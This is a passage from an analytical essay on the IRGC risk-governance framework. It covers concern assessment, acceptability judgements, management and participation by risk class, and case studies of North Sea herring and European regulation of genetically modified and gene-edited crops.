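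It therefore matters a great deal who sets the conventions for assessing a risk. In 2005, Renn wrote that scientists set them, or assessors and managers together. By 2017, the IRGC wanted stakeholders to take part in pre-assessment too. There they can question a convention while it can still change, although many conventions are older than the dispute and apply to thousands of substances.

### Concern assessment

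A concern assessment is a study of what people associate with a risk, including any benefits they expect, and of how they are likely to react. Renn assigns it to social scientists and economists, who can use surveys, focus groups, economic models and structured hearings.

They also estimate indirect damage. If the imaginary chemical warehouse had a small fire that hurt nobody, insurers might still raise their premiums and residents might stop trusting the licensing authority. Public reactions can spread the damage far beyond the original event, which researchers call "social amplification of risk". Conversely, people may play down a serious danger and obstruct protection against it.

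Such a study can help explain why experts and the public disagree. In research from 1999 that the IRGC cites, 65% of the public rated the risks of nuclear power in their own country as more than "very small", while few experts did. Perhaps the public overestimated the chance of an accident, gave more weight to a possible catastrophe or distrusted the experts. Better information could correct an overestimate, but it could not settle how much weight a catastrophe deserves. Researchers therefore need to ask people how worried they are and why.

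Renn offers two lists of things to look for. One, from a 2004 draft by the UK Treasury, has six factors. The other is the four-part version of the WBGU's mobilisation criterion, which covers injustice, psychological stress, potential for social conflict, and spill-over effects.

| Treasury factor | Question at the warehouse | Closest part of the mobilisation criterion |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiarity and experience** | Have the neighbours lived near chemicals before? | None |
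| **Understanding of the hazard** | Do they know what could explode and how far the blast would reach? | None |
| **Equity, including between generations** | Do they bear the danger while the owner takes the profit? | Injustice |
| **Fear and dread** | Does the thought of an explosion distress them? | Psychological stress |
| **Personal or institutional control** | Can they, or the authority, make the owner act? | None |
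| **Trust in those managing the risk** | Do they believe the owner and the authority? | Spill-over effects, which include lost credibility |

The Treasury's list has no equivalent to the potential for social conflict. Its factors mostly help explain why people object, whereas conflict potential is a forecast of how much pressure they will put on regulators. When Renn wrote, nobody had yet reported how well the Treasury's method worked in practice.

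Renn warned against confusing concern assessment with direct stakeholder involvement. A researcher may interview the warehouse's neighbours without giving them any say over the licence. At this stage, Renn wanted them to take part only if they knew something that would improve the assessment, such as which streets the chemical lorries use. By 2009, the IRGC had relaxed this position. It still wanted qualified social scientists to study perceptions, but it listed the failure to involve stakeholders in risk assessment as a separate fault, partly because people are less likely to trust an assessment that excluded them.

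### The traffic-light judgement

The results of both assessments go into the judgement of whether a risk is acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. Renn presents these three categories as a traffic light, on a graph with probability on the vertical axis and the extent of the consequences on the horizontal. Acceptable risks occupy a green area near the origin, intolerable risks a red area in the opposite corner, and tolerable risks a yellow area between them.

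The risk assessment determines a risk's position on the graph. The graph has no axis for concerns, so they can affect the verdict only if someone moves the boundaries between the colours or gives weight to reasons that the graph leaves out. Suppose a concern assessment at the warehouse finds that the neighbours accept the estimated risk of an explosion but object to bearing it without any benefit. The explosion stays at the same point on the graph, but an authority that would have called the risk acceptable might now call it only tolerable, and require the owner to pay compensation or store less explosive material.

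Renn calls drawing the boundaries one of the hardest tasks in risk governance and gives no formula for it. To draw them, Britain's Health and Safety Executive compared chemical risks with other risks, and some Swiss cantons tried round tables of industry representatives, officials, environmentalists and neighbours. Renn also wants evaluators to ask whether society needs the activity and whether a substitute exists. He would reserve this elaborate procedure for risks whose tolerability people dispute.

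In 2017 the IRGC gave the Internet of Things, meaning everyday objects with network connections, as an example of an acceptable risk because users put convenience ahead of security, whether "intentionally or unintentionally". But someone who buys a connected baby monitor without knowing that strangers can break into it has not judged the risk. A concern assessment could have shown what buyers knew.

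### Management and communication

After the judgement, managers can avoid a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else (an insurer, for example) or knowingly keep it. Renn asks them to compare the options for effectiveness, cost, side effects, fairness and public acceptance, among other criteria. They then monitor the results and start the process again if they find new hazards.

In many older procedures, officials communicated mainly to explain a decision they had already made. The IRGC wants a two-way exchange from the start. It uses the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy to show how communication can fail. Six days before the earthquake, local officials met members of a national commission on major risks. According to the IRGC, the scientists explained that the evidence was uncertain, but the authorities told residents that the scientists had ruled out an imminent major earthquake.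 A court convicted the commission members of manslaughter, but higher courts later cleared the scientists.

### North Sea herring

In 2017, the IRGC used the North Sea herring fishery as an example of risk and concern assessment working together. In its account, regulators ignored early warnings, the stock collapsed in 1975, and the fishery closed until 1981. When new warnings came in 1995, regulators quickly restricted catches, and by 2003 the stock had recovered without another closure. The IRGC attributes much of this success to combining a scientific assessment with an assessment of the concerns of fishermen and the industry.

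Fisheries scientists confirm the collapse and recovery. Dickey-Collas, Nash and colleagues (2010), in *Lessons learned from stock collapse and recovery of North Sea herring*, report that the spawning stock (the total weight of breeding fish) fell from more than 2 million tonnes in the 1960s to less than 50,000 by the mid-1970s, and later recovered to around 1 million. The IRGC's explanation is harder to confirm. Simmonds (2007), in *Comparison of two periods of North Sea herring stock management*, compared the periods after 1970 and after 1995, which began with the stock in a similar state.

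| | From 1970 | From 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| **Spawning stock at the start** | About 400,000 tonnes | About 400,000 tonnes |
| **First response** | Short seasonal closures and more research | A catch limit of 159,000 tonnes for 1996, down from 429,000 |
| **Catch in the first two years** | 563,000, then 520,000 tonnes | 534,000, then 275,000 tonnes |
| **Outcome** | Collapse, and closure from 1977 to 1983 | Recovery by 2003 |

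In the 1970s, regulators heard the warnings but lacked the power or the votes to act. The Northeast Atlantic Fisheries Commission at first had no authority to set catch limits. Once it did, its member countries would agree only to limits too high to restrict fishing. The limit for 1975 was 494,000 tonnes, and boats caught 313,000. Delegates complained about short-term losses and how countries would share the cuts. The commission therefore already knew many of the industry's concerns, and those concerns helped to block action.

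The later response was also slower than the IRGC suggests. By 1994, the estimated spawning stock had fallen to half its 1990 level, but scientists did not change their advice. After they finally called for a sharp reduction, managers cut the 1996 limit partway through the year. In 1997, the EU and Norway agreed on a rule for setting future catches. Boats continued to exceed the limits, but they caught much less than before.

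Simmonds credits the recovery to sound science, stakeholders' wish to preserve the stock and an organisation with the authority to decide. In 2009, the IRGC credited the industry's support, which it attributed to memories of the collapse and, perhaps more importantly, to a small number of companies with enough capital to plan ahead. Neither explanation includes a social-science study of concerns. The IRGC's 2017 account mentions that affected parties took part in the decision on quotas, but Renn wanted to keep such direct involvement separate from concern assessment.

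The herring case is better evidence for giving regulators authority and winning the industry's support than for concern assessment. It is also a fairly easy test, because fishermen and regulators both needed the herring to survive and disagreed mainly about how much to give up and when. The recovery did not make the stock secure. The number of young fish fell again in the 2000s, which *Recruitment in a changing environment* (Payne, Hatfield and colleagues, 2009) linked to changes in the environment.

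### Objections from both sides

Some critics think that concern assessment lets fear influence decisions too much. According to the IRGC, consumers often consider preservatives more dangerous than scientific assessments suggest, and germs in food less dangerous. A food agency that followed these perceptions might spend money on addressing preservatives when spending it on kitchen hygiene would prevent more illness. On this view, officials should correct mistaken fears through education and leave them out of the decision.

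Renn answers by distinguishing between raising a concern, which anyone may do, and estimating a risk, which takes expertise. Shoppers can ask the agency to examine preservatives, and can value being able to avoid them, but toxicologists should estimate how much illness they cause. This answer is good when people disagree about the size of a harm. It is weaker for the potential for protest, because a groundless fear can lead as many people to protest as a sound one. Renn wants managers to foresee protest as a consequence of the risk, but he also lists it as a consideration in judging whether the risk is tolerable. People who can organise may therefore get more protection than people who are equally worried but cannot.

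The opposite objection is that concern assessment still treats the public as an object of study, because researchers choose the questions and interpret the answers. Researchers surveying the town chosen for the nuclear waste repository might ask how much people fear radiation and miss their anger at having to take the whole country's waste. Some theorists go further, arguing that no universal standard puts scientific ideas of risk above anyone else's, so all groups should negotiate as equals. Renn's distinction between concerns and estimates rules this out. He answers the milder objection by arguing that people can take part directly at other stages. They can help weigh the options for managing a risk and, if the risk is ambiguous, challenge its framing and every later step.

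Some of the IRGC's 2017 advice supports the critics. It lists biases that affect how people judge risks and suggests that authorities use them. For instance, because people tend to stay with a default option, authorities should make the default the one that suits people best. This may be harmless when a canteen puts the healthy food first. In a dispute over whether to tolerate a risk, it would let officials use what they learned about people's concerns to steer people towards a choice the officials had already made. Renn's reply therefore depends on how much influence people have at the other stages, which the IRGC varies by knowledge class.

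## Matching management and participation to each class, 2002 to 2017

The IRGC gives the general public almost no part in decisions about simple risks and a large part in decisions about ambiguous ones. Its technical advice also varies by class. In the 2005 white paper, Renn distinguished measures aimed at the source of a danger, such as a chemical, from measures that protect what it might harm, such as a building, a human body or an ecosystem.

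| Class | Measures aimed at the source | Measures that protect what it might harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Routine regulation, such as technical standards and labels | Routine regulation, such as seat belt laws |
| **Complex** | Expert analysis, followed by ordinary cost-benefit methods | Robustness: safety factors, spare equipment, building codes |
| **Uncertain** | Precaution: containment, ALARA, small reversible steps | Resilience: several ways to meet a need, flexible emergency plans |
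| **Ambiguous** | Discourse | Discourse |

### Routine regulation and robustness

For a simple risk, the law usually sets the goal and accident statistics show which measures work. A road authority choosing between crash barriers and speed cameras can compare how many lives each would save per euro. Renn also accepts trial and error where a mistake would do little harm. He wants regulators to review simple risks regularly because they are often less simple than they looked.

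With a complex risk, experts first pool what they know, and managers then weigh costs and benefits in the usual way. Meanwhile, managers can make people or structures more robust, meaning better able to withstand a foreseen threat. Iodine tablets do this for people near a nuclear reactor, because a thyroid gland full of ordinary iodine absorbs less of the radioactive kind.

Safety factors, such as the hundredfold margin in food toxicology, allow for people who are more sensitive than average. Renn gives the normal range as 10 to 100 for workers and 100 to 1,000 for the public, which includes children and sick people. Factors used in practice can fall outside these ranges. International guidelines for radio waves start from about 4 watts absorbed per kilogram of body weight, enough to warm the body by roughly 1°C, and divide it by 10 for workers and 50 for the public.

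Redundancy means installing spare equipment. It helps less when one cause can disable every unit, as with the factory's three safety valves. Suppose each of two cooling pumps fails 1 time in 100 when needed, and a tenth of the failures come from a manufacturing defect that stops every pump of that model. Both pumps then fail together about 1 time in 900, rather than the 1 in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent. A third pump of the same model would improve this only to about 1 in 1,000. A pump of a different design would help much more, which is why Renn asks for safety devices that are diverse as well as redundant.

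### Precaution and resilience

Engineers can set a safety factor only if they know roughly where harm begins. When they don't know this, Renn recommends introducing a technology in small steps that managers can stop or reverse. The IRGC added in 2017 that regulators can plan the revision of a rule when they first write it, and fund research to inform that revision. It gave as examples Dutch flood management and the European Medicines Agency's licensing of new drugs.

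Small steps reveal only harms that are common and quick enough to show up. Suppose 1,000 people try a product that kills one user in 10,000 each year. The chance that it kills nobody in the first year is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If 10 million people then use it, it will kill about 1,000 of them in a year.

Regulators who can't estimate a probability can still measure some traits of the hazard. Renn recommends using three of the WBGU's criteria, persistence, ubiquity and reversibility, as proxies for the missing estimate. Laboratory tests can often show within months how fast a chemical breaks down, but any illness it causes may take decades to appear.

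Suppose factories release one tonne a year of each of two chemicals, one with a half-life of 10 days and the other with a half-life of 10 years. In the long run, the environment will contain about 40 kg of the first and 14 tonnes of the second. If scientists then discover that both are harmful and the factories stop, the first will almost disappear within four months, but 7 tonnes of the second will remain after ten years.

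Persistence is therefore a good measure of how long a mistake would last, though it doesn't reliably show how likely one is. Glass, for example, is very persistent but mostly harmless. The EU's chemicals law, REACH, still gives persistence great weight. Authorities can make companies seek permission to use a substance that is very persistent and builds up strongly in living things, even without proof that it is toxic. Renn's *Risk Governance, Precaution, and Policy Making* presents the law's reliance on hazard properties as an application of precaution.

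ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable", comes from radiation protection. An operator who already meets the legal limit keeps reducing exposure until a further reduction would cost too much for what it achieves. A hospital might buy a €1,000 screen that halves its staff's dose but not spend €50,000 to cut the remainder by 1%. Radiation regulators can defend such choices because they assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, which lets them value each reduction. With a truly uncertain risk, nobody knows what a reduction is worth, so "reasonably" may mean whatever the operator can afford.

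Resilience is the ability to keep working or recover after a surprise. A town with two separate water sources is more resilient than a town with one, because it can use the second if anything contaminates the first. In Renn's account, robustness protects against threats known in advance and resilience protects against unknown ones. The IRGC blurred this distinction in 2017 by saying that robust measures should withstand even events that people have not fully anticipated. The overlap matters little in practice, since a generator bought for winter storms will also run after a cyberattack.

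### One phone mast, four discourses

The IRGC calls its rule for participation an escalator because each step from simple to ambiguous risk brings in more people. According to Renn, each step also adds a kind of conflict, first over knowledge for complex risks, then over how to balance risks and benefits for uncertain ones, and finally over values for ambiguous ones.

| Class | Discourse | Who joins | Main question | Closure |
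|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Instrumental | Agency staff, the operator and people directly exposed | What is the cheapest way to meet the standard? | A measure that works |
| **Complex** | Epistemological | Outside experts and others with relevant knowledge | What is the best estimate? | A shared estimate, or a clear account of why estimates differ |
| **Uncertain** | Reflective | Industry and directly affected groups | How much uncertainty are the benefits worth? | An agreed extra margin of safety |
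| **Ambiguous** | Participative | Representatives of the wider public | What do people value, and is this really about risk? | Shared values, or an option that opponents can tolerate |

Closure here means that the participants have reached a joint result. A public authority may still have to make the decision.

Suppose a phone company wants to put a mast on a roof 50 metres from a primary school. The application looks routine at first. If the antenna sends the equivalent of 1,000 watts towards the school, the exposure there is 1,000 ÷ (4π × 50²), or about 0.03 watts per square metre. The international limit for the public at 900 MHz, a common phone frequency, is 4.5 watts per square metre, so the school would receive less than 1% of the limit. Officials and the company settle details such as a barrier to keep roof workers away from the antenna in an instrumental discourse.

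The school's consultant then points out that the roof already carries other antennas and that nearby buildings reflect their signals. The planning office needs an epistemological discourse, which Renn (2012) calls "epistemic" in *Stakeholder and Public Involvement in Environmental Policy Making*. Anyone with relevant knowledge may join, whether from a university, the company or a campaign group. One suitable method is a group Delphi, in which small groups of experts make separate estimates. The groups furthest from the rest defend their figures, then the organisers reshuffle the groups and repeat the process until the estimates stop changing.

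Suppose the experts agree that exposure is 2% of the limit. Some parents reply that the limit guards against heating and may not cover decades of weak exposure. They can point out that in 2011 IARC classified radio-frequency fields as possibly carcinogenic, the category it later chose for aspartame. The hazard traits are mixed, because switching off the mast removes the field immediately, but any illness it had caused might remain.

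In a reflective discourse, the company, the school and the neighbours discuss how much extra protection they want and what they would give up for it. They might agree to tilt the antenna away from the playground and review the permit after five years. Parents who insisted on the largest margin, such as moving the mast a kilometre away, could increase their children's total exposure, because phones transmit more strongly when reception is poor, and a phone held to the head usually exposes its user to far more radiation than a distant mast does.

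Limiting this step to affected groups is easy with a mast, whose signal weakens quickly with distance. It is harder with a chemical that may spread anywhere, because the uncertainty includes who will be affected.

Other residents have objections that no safety margin would meet. They may resent that a company profits from a danger their children cannot refuse, or they may not want better reception at all. A participative discourse would also include people from further away, such as commuters who need the signal. It could be a citizens' jury, in which randomly chosen residents hear witnesses for several days and then make a recommendation. Typically only 5 to 10% of those invited agree to take part, so random selection does not guarantee a representative group.

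Renn wants participants to make binding collective decisions only where these are necessary. Shoppers who disagree about food additives can often buy different food, so they don't need a collective decision. A mast exposes everyone in range, so the town has to decide for all of them.

Officials may prefer to answer such objections with a technical concession. Renn lists extra risk reduction in response to controversy as one version of precaution and calls it "appeasement policy". Halving the new mast's power would reduce the school's exposure a little, but residents who wanted a say in where the mast goes would still not have one.

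The Dutch researcher Marjolein van Asselt has criticized the scheme for tying each class too rigidly to one form of discussion. Renn acknowledges the criticism and replies that he meant the scheme as general orientation, not a strict recipe. The mast example supports her criticism, since all four disputes could begin on the day the company applies. Holding a jury for every mast would also be absurd in a country with tens of thousands of them. It would make more sense to debate the siting rules once, nationally, and leave most individual masts to the lower steps.

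### Whether participation improves decisions

In *Democracy in Practice* (2002), the best-known early survey of results, Beierle and Cayford examined 239 cases from 30 years of public involvement in American environmental decisions. They judged the cases against five goals: bringing public values into decisions, making better decisions, resolving conflict, building trust and informing the public. They concluded that public involvement had improved policy.

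*The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle 2000), an earlier paper on the same cases, explains the method. Researchers screened more than 1,800 published case studies, kept 239 and scored each on over 100 attributes, usually as low, medium or high. Pairs of researchers scored the same cases until they consistently agreed on two thirds of the scores, then each worked mostly alone. That is a modest standard, because two people choosing at random among three scores would agree a third of the time.

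In most cases, Beierle found evidence that the decision was better than the alternatives or that participants had contributed new information, ideas or analysis. Processes that aimed at consensus scored higher on quality than others. This does not show that seeking consensus improved the decisions, since organisers may attempt it mainly in easier disputes.

Beierle had no comparable set of decisions made without the public, and one of the quality criteria was simply whether participants or case-study writers thought the decision had improved. Successful cases may also be more likely to be published, although Beierle checked for this and found little effect on the main conclusions. More than 80% of the cases concerned a single place, such as a contaminated site or a park, so the survey is more relevant to a decision about one mast than to a national policy on masts. It also cannot show whether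 the escalator assigns the right discourse to each class, because the IRGC had not yet published the scheme.

Direct comparisons are rare. Beierle cites a 1997 study in which the legal scholar Cary Coglianese compared American regulations that agencies had negotiated with interested parties with ordinary ones. Coglianese looked at speed and conflict, not quality, and found that negotiation neither saved time nor prevented lawsuits.

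Organisers of citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls choose participants at random because open meetings tend to attract people with firm views. Critics made the same complaint about Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified crops. In a deliberative poll, a random sample answers the same questions before and after discussing them. In one such poll, in September 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues. Compared with a control group that did not attend, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. Because it had a control group, the poll is better evidence that discussion can change opinions than a case survey is. But no decision depended on the poll, so it could not show whether discussion leads to better decisions.

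Ireland's citizens' assembly had more influence. Its 99 randomly chosen members considered abortion over five weekends in 2016 and 2017, and 64% of those voting favoured allowing it without restriction as to reasons. In a 2018 referendum, 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. The similar percentages suggest that the members were a fair guide to informed public opinion on a normative dispute. But they did not reach a consensus, and a referendum was still needed to settle the law.

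### Whether tolerance of a decision is enough

A sceptic could say that discourse merely organises consent, because the company gets its mast after an evening of discussion and the residents and the company still disagree as much as before. Renn and Schweizer (2008), in *Inclusive Risk Governance*, describe a "post-modern" school of thought that partly agrees. It holds that deliberation does not resolve conflicts but can ease the pressure they create and show officials what people want.

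Renn and Schweizer favour deliberation that aims at agreement, but they regard full consensus, in which everyone prefers a new option to the one they first wanted, as the exception. A less ambitious outcome is compromise, in which each side gives up part of its claim and accepts its second or third choice. In a "tolerated consensus", some people lose but do not use their veto because they recognise that the option serves the common good. Renn and Schweizer report that this often happened in their own work, particularly in disputes over where to build something. If participants cannot reach even a tolerated consensus, they may at least learn exactly why they disagree, and a parliament, an agency or the voters can then choose.

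Discussion can lead to a decision without ending disagreement, just as elections and court cases do without persuading the losers. In 2017, the IRGC described the aim of discussion as tolerance and mutual understanding, with reconciliation as an eventual hope.

This answer is weaker when the losers have no veto. Residents near a mast can seldom block it, so their silence after the permit may mean that they accept the reasons, or only that they are tired or cannot afford a lawyer. Officials cannot tell which is true just from seeing that the protests have stopped. They would learn more by asking whether the organisers had been willing to accept "no mast here" as an outcome, and whether the losers would agree to the same procedure next time.

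Tolerance also counts for less when a decision is hard to reverse. Residents who tolerate a mast can ask the council to remove it at the five-year review, but people who tolerate the release of a persistent chemical cannot reverse it by changing their minds later. Many of the people exposed to the chemical will also have had no part in the discussion.

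## Genetically modified crops in Europe, 1998 to 2026

The IRGC uses genetically modified crops as its example of an ambiguous risk. Breeders alter the DNA of these plants in the laboratory, and most early varieties either resisted insect pests or survived a weedkiller that would kill ordinary crops. European governments responded with precaution, expert reviews and, in Britain, a national public debate. In 2015 they also agreed to let each country decide for itself, a remedy that is not on the IRGC's escalator.

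### The freeze on approvals

In the 1990s, a company that wanted to market a modified crop in the EU applied to one member state. If that government and the European Commission's scientists were satisfied with the safety assessment, the other member states could vote on the application. Approvals stopped in October 1998. The UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004) attributes this to several governments that had said they would oppose any new crop until the EU had rules for labelling modified products and tracing them through the food chain.

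The governments' condition for ending the freeze was only partly about safety, although the freeze looked like a precaution. Tracing a product makes it easier to recall if someone discovers a danger, but a label mainly lets people refuse the product for whatever reason they like. Under the rules that took effect in 2004, even refined oil from a modified plant needed a label, although no test could detect modified material in it. That label helped shoppers who objected to how farmers grew the crop, but it was of little use to a toxicologist.

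The United States, Canada and Argentina took the EU to the World Trade Organization in 2003. American officials estimated that their farmers were losing $300 million a year in sales. The EU denied that a moratorium existed, but a WTO panel found that one had lasted from June 1999 to August 2003 (WTO, 2006). The panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delays" and found such delays for 24 of the 27 products in the complaint. It also ruled against several countries' bans on crops that the EU had already approved, because the bans were not based on adequate risk assessments.

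The panel rejected most of the other complaints about the moratorium and, according to a trade-press report reposted by Our World Is Not for Sale, declined to settle the legal status of the precautionary principle. The EU could therefore still refuse a crop, provided it finished the assessment in reasonable time. The ruling was harder on national governments whose voters disliked industrial farming or corporate patents, because those objections might be legitimate but were not a risk assessment.

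### One technology in several classes

In 1999, Klinke and Renn put genetic engineering under Pythia, the type for risks whose probability and damage are both uncertain. In the 2005 white paper, Renn listed the long-term effects of releasing modified species into the environment under uncertainty, and modified food under normative ambiguity. By 2017, the IRGC was using modified crops to illustrate ambiguity, although the same text listed releasing new organisms before a complete assessment as an example of uncertainty.

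The 2005 white paper's distinction between uncertainty and ambiguity is defensible, because whether a modified plant would invade new habitats over several decades is a different question from whether people should have to eat modified food. But a single application to grow maize can raise both questions, and the white paper has no rule for combining the procedures for each.

In its 2017 account, which is harder to defend, the IRGC says that ambiguity arose from the conflicting perspectives of industry and the public, and that the Commission "consequently" ruled that a precautionary approach was necessary. Yet the IRGC prescribes discourse for ambiguity and reserves precaution for uncertainty. The Commission may have been responding to the uncertain part of the problem, but then the example does not show how to handle the ambiguous part.

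### How GM Nation? worked

In 2001, Britain's Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an official advisory body with members from several sides of the dispute, called for a public debate before any commercial planting. The government agreed to hold one alongside a scientific review and an economic study. The debate, GM Nation?, is the main national trial of what the IRGC later named participative discourse, in which members of the wider public discuss what they value.

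*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes how the debate was designed. In November 2002, the organisers held nine workshops of 16 to 20 people, eight of them with people who had not been active on the issue. The aim was to learn how ordinary citizens saw the subject and let them set the questions. The main debate ran from 3 June to 18 July 2003.

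| Part of the debate | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| **Six large public meetings** | Anyone | About 1,000 people |
| **All open meetings, including more than 600 local ones** | Anyone | About 20,000 people |
| **Website** | Anyone | More than 24,000 visitors |
| **Feedback questionnaire** | Anyone | 36,553 responses |
| **Ten closed groups** | People recruited to reflect the population | 77 people |

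The closed groups met twice, two weeks apart. Between meetings, members read about the subject, talked to other people and kept diaries. The organisers wanted to check whether people who had not volunteered for a debate on modified crops would think differently from those who had.

The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that just over half of the participants in the open debate wanted genetically modified crops never to be grown in Britain. Members of the closed groups also opposed early commercial planting, but they generally wanted a delay and were less sure of their views. After two weeks, they were more convinced of the possible medical benefits and more worried about the risks.

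This counts against the idea that people oppose the technology only because they know too little about it. The evidence is thin, though, because even a random sample of 77 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. There was also no similar group that skipped the discussions, so news coverage during those two weeks could have caused some of the change.

### Whether the participants spoke for the public

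A very large number of people answered the open questionnaire, but they had chosen to take part. To check the results, the independent evaluators commissioned a survey that put the same attitude questions to a representative sample of 1,363 people in Britain. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, found that many people were ambivalent and others were firmly opposed.

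Press reports reposted in GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* give the survey figures as 36% opposed, 13% in favour and 39% undecided. In the official report on the debate, more than four in five people were against modified crops. If both figures measured the same opinion, opponents must have been at least seven times as likely as everyone else to return a questionnaire. More responses would not have corrected this imbalance, because it came from who chose to answer.

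The evaluators also judged the debate against criteria from earlier research, such as independence, transparency and influence on policy. They found that participants generally enjoyed the workshops and large meetings and thought them fair, but that the participants were not representative, had too little time and had only a minor influence on policy. A committee of MPs called the debate an opportunity missed. But according to slides published by the Foundation for Science and Technology (2004), 34% of the survey respondents thought such debates would be very useful for other new technologies, and 43% thought they would be fairly useful.

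One member of the evaluation team had helped write the criteria, and the team received the organisers' objectives only after the first workshop. Neither fact casts much doubt on the main findings, because the survey provides separate evidence of the bias in the sample and the government's next decision is on record.

### What the government did next

The government had also paid for large farm trials that compared wildlife in fields of modified, weedkiller-resistant crops with wildlife in conventional fields. The results for three crops appeared in October 2003, three months after the debate ended. Modified maize was better for many groups of wildlife than conventional maize, but modified beet and spring oilseed rape were worse than their conventional equivalents because farmers could kill more of the weeds that feed insects and birds.

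In March 2004, the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced a decision on each crop in line with these results. According to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament, the government would oppose growing the beet and the rape under the weed control used in the trials. It agreed in principle to the maize, provided that farmers managed it as in the trials or in another way that did not harm the environment, and that the companies monitored changes in weedkiller use on conventional maize.

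Even the trial results were disputed. Farmers had sprayed much of the conventional maize with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was phasing out. Critics said the trials had only shown that modified maize did better than a method that farmers would have to give up. Beckett replied that a further assessment in *Nature* supported the original conclusion. This is a good example of interpretative ambiguity, because both sides could accept the counts of weeds and insects and still disagree about the right comparison.

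The opposition's spokesman claimed the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed commercial planting, and asked what the point of it had been. Beckett answered that the advisory commission had never intended it as a referendum. She was right that a self-selected sample could not serve as one. But the government had promised to take lay views into account, and Rowe and colleagues found no clear sign of the debate's results in the policy. Beckett argued that strict regulation and labelling met the public's wishes, but the EU was already introducing labelling, so that was not a result of the debate.

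Liability Risk and Insurance's *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out* reported that a company had withdrawn after the government accepted GM maize, the only crop it had accepted. The withdrawal gave opponents of early planting the result they wanted, although no agreement had been reached.

GM Nation? showed what people cared about, including choice, trust and who would benefit, but it did much less to settle the dispute. It was also an incomplete test of participative discourse, because nobody asked the participants to agree on anything. They had no draft decision to accept or reject, and no way to trade, for example, a longer delay for stricter rules on weedkillers.

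The timetable made matters worse, because participants discussed whether Britain should grow these crops before they could see the evidence the government would use to decide which ones to support. The Open University adds that people found it especially unhelpful to separate the social questions from the science and economics. This is a problem for proposals to have experts settle the facts in one forum while the public discusses values in another. The two forums can run in parallel, but participants in each need to see the other's results before they finish.

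### Letting countries differ

In 2015, the EU stopped seeking a single cultivation policy for all member states. Directive 2015/412 lets a member state restrict or ban the growing of a genetically modified crop on its territory even after the EU has authorised it. The government can cite reasons such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects, but these may not contradict the EU's environmental risk assessment.

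This is close to the division of labour that Renn recommended. European experts assess the evidence once for everyone, and each country then decides what to tolerate. Governments no longer had to present objections to industrial farming as doubts about safety, an argument that had failed at the World Trade Organization. In 2015, 17 member states and four regions, including Scotland and Wales, opted out, but Spain, the main European grower of modified maize, did not.

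The directive let countries with different values adopt different rules without first persuading each other. It did not do the same for people within a country. German farmers who wanted to plant the maize and Spaniards who objected to it remained in the minority, and the directive gave them no new way to discuss it. The deadlock in Brussels also continued. In 2017, member states again failed to reach the required majority for or against two new types of modified maize, although any of them could have kept the crops out of its own fields.

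### When the crop crosses the border

An opt-out is useful only if a country that refuses a risk can avoid it. With maize, this is largely possible. Beckett told Parliament that maize has no wild relatives in Britain and that stray plants were very unlikely to survive a British winter. But maize pollen travels, so the directive requires countries that grow modified crops to prevent contamination across their borders, unless geography makes this unnecessary.

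Suppose a maize field lies just across the border from modified maize. Pollen reaches the nearest tenth of the field, where 5% of the grain is modified, compared with 0.2% in the rest. The share over the whole harvest is (0.1 × 5%) + (0.9 × 0.2%), or 0.68%. A conventional farmer can sell the grain without a GM label because it is below the EU's 0.9% threshold. But when the threshold came in, most European organic certifiers allowed no detectable modified material, in practice a limit of 0.1%. An organic farmer under that rule could not have sold the crop as organic, even if their own country had banned modified maize.

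The Commission also proposed letting member states ban the use of imported genetically modified food and animal feed, but the European Parliament rejected this in 2015. Many members feared that such bans would bring back border checks within the single market. Farmers in a country that grew no modified crops could therefore still feed imported ones to their cattle.

National choice works much less well when one country's decision can expose all the others to harm. Suppose a modified plant could spread across the continent once it escaped, and had a 1% chance of escaping each year from any country that grew it. If 10 of 27 countries grew it, the yearly chance of an escape would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, and the 17 that refused would face the same danger as the growers. If one more country refused, the chance would fall only to about 8.6%, so that country would give up the benefits and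 keep nearly all of the risk. The refusing countries would need a common rule, or an agreement under which the growers limited the danger or paid for any damage.

### The new rules for gene-edited plants

Newer techniques have reopened the question of which plants the dispute should cover. In targeted mutagenesis, breeders change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point. In cisgenesis, they add genes from a plant with which it could naturally cross. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that organisms produced by new mutagenesis techniques fell under the existing law on genetically modified organisms. The European Commission proposed separate rules in 2023, and the EU adopted them on 17 June 2026 as Regulation 2026/1388. They entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old law covers these plants until then.

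The new law divides plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques into two categories (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026).

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Genetic changes** | Few, and possible through conventional breeding | More extensive or complex |
| **Before sale** | Officials verify the category | Full risk assessment and authorisation |
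| **Labelling** | Seeds and other planting material | Full labelling and tracing |
| **National ban on growing** | No opt-out | Allowed |
| **Organic farming** | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Legislators have in effect decided that category 1 plants raise no more questions than conventionally bred ones. This may be sound on safety, since a mutation has the same effect whether it arose in a laboratory or in nature, and governments can still take emergency measures if a plant turns out to be dangerous. But similarity to conventional plants does not address objections to patents or to the technique itself, and people with those objections lose both the food label and their government's opt-out.

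The legislators considered a plant's traits as well as its genetic similarity to conventionally bred plants. A plant that tolerates weedkillers or produces a known insecticide always goes into category 2, even if conventional breeding could have produced it. The British farm trials support treating weedkiller tolerance differently, because the harm to wildlife came from how farmers controlled weeds, not from the altered DNA. The ban in organic farming also covers category 1, although the law allows unavoidable traces.

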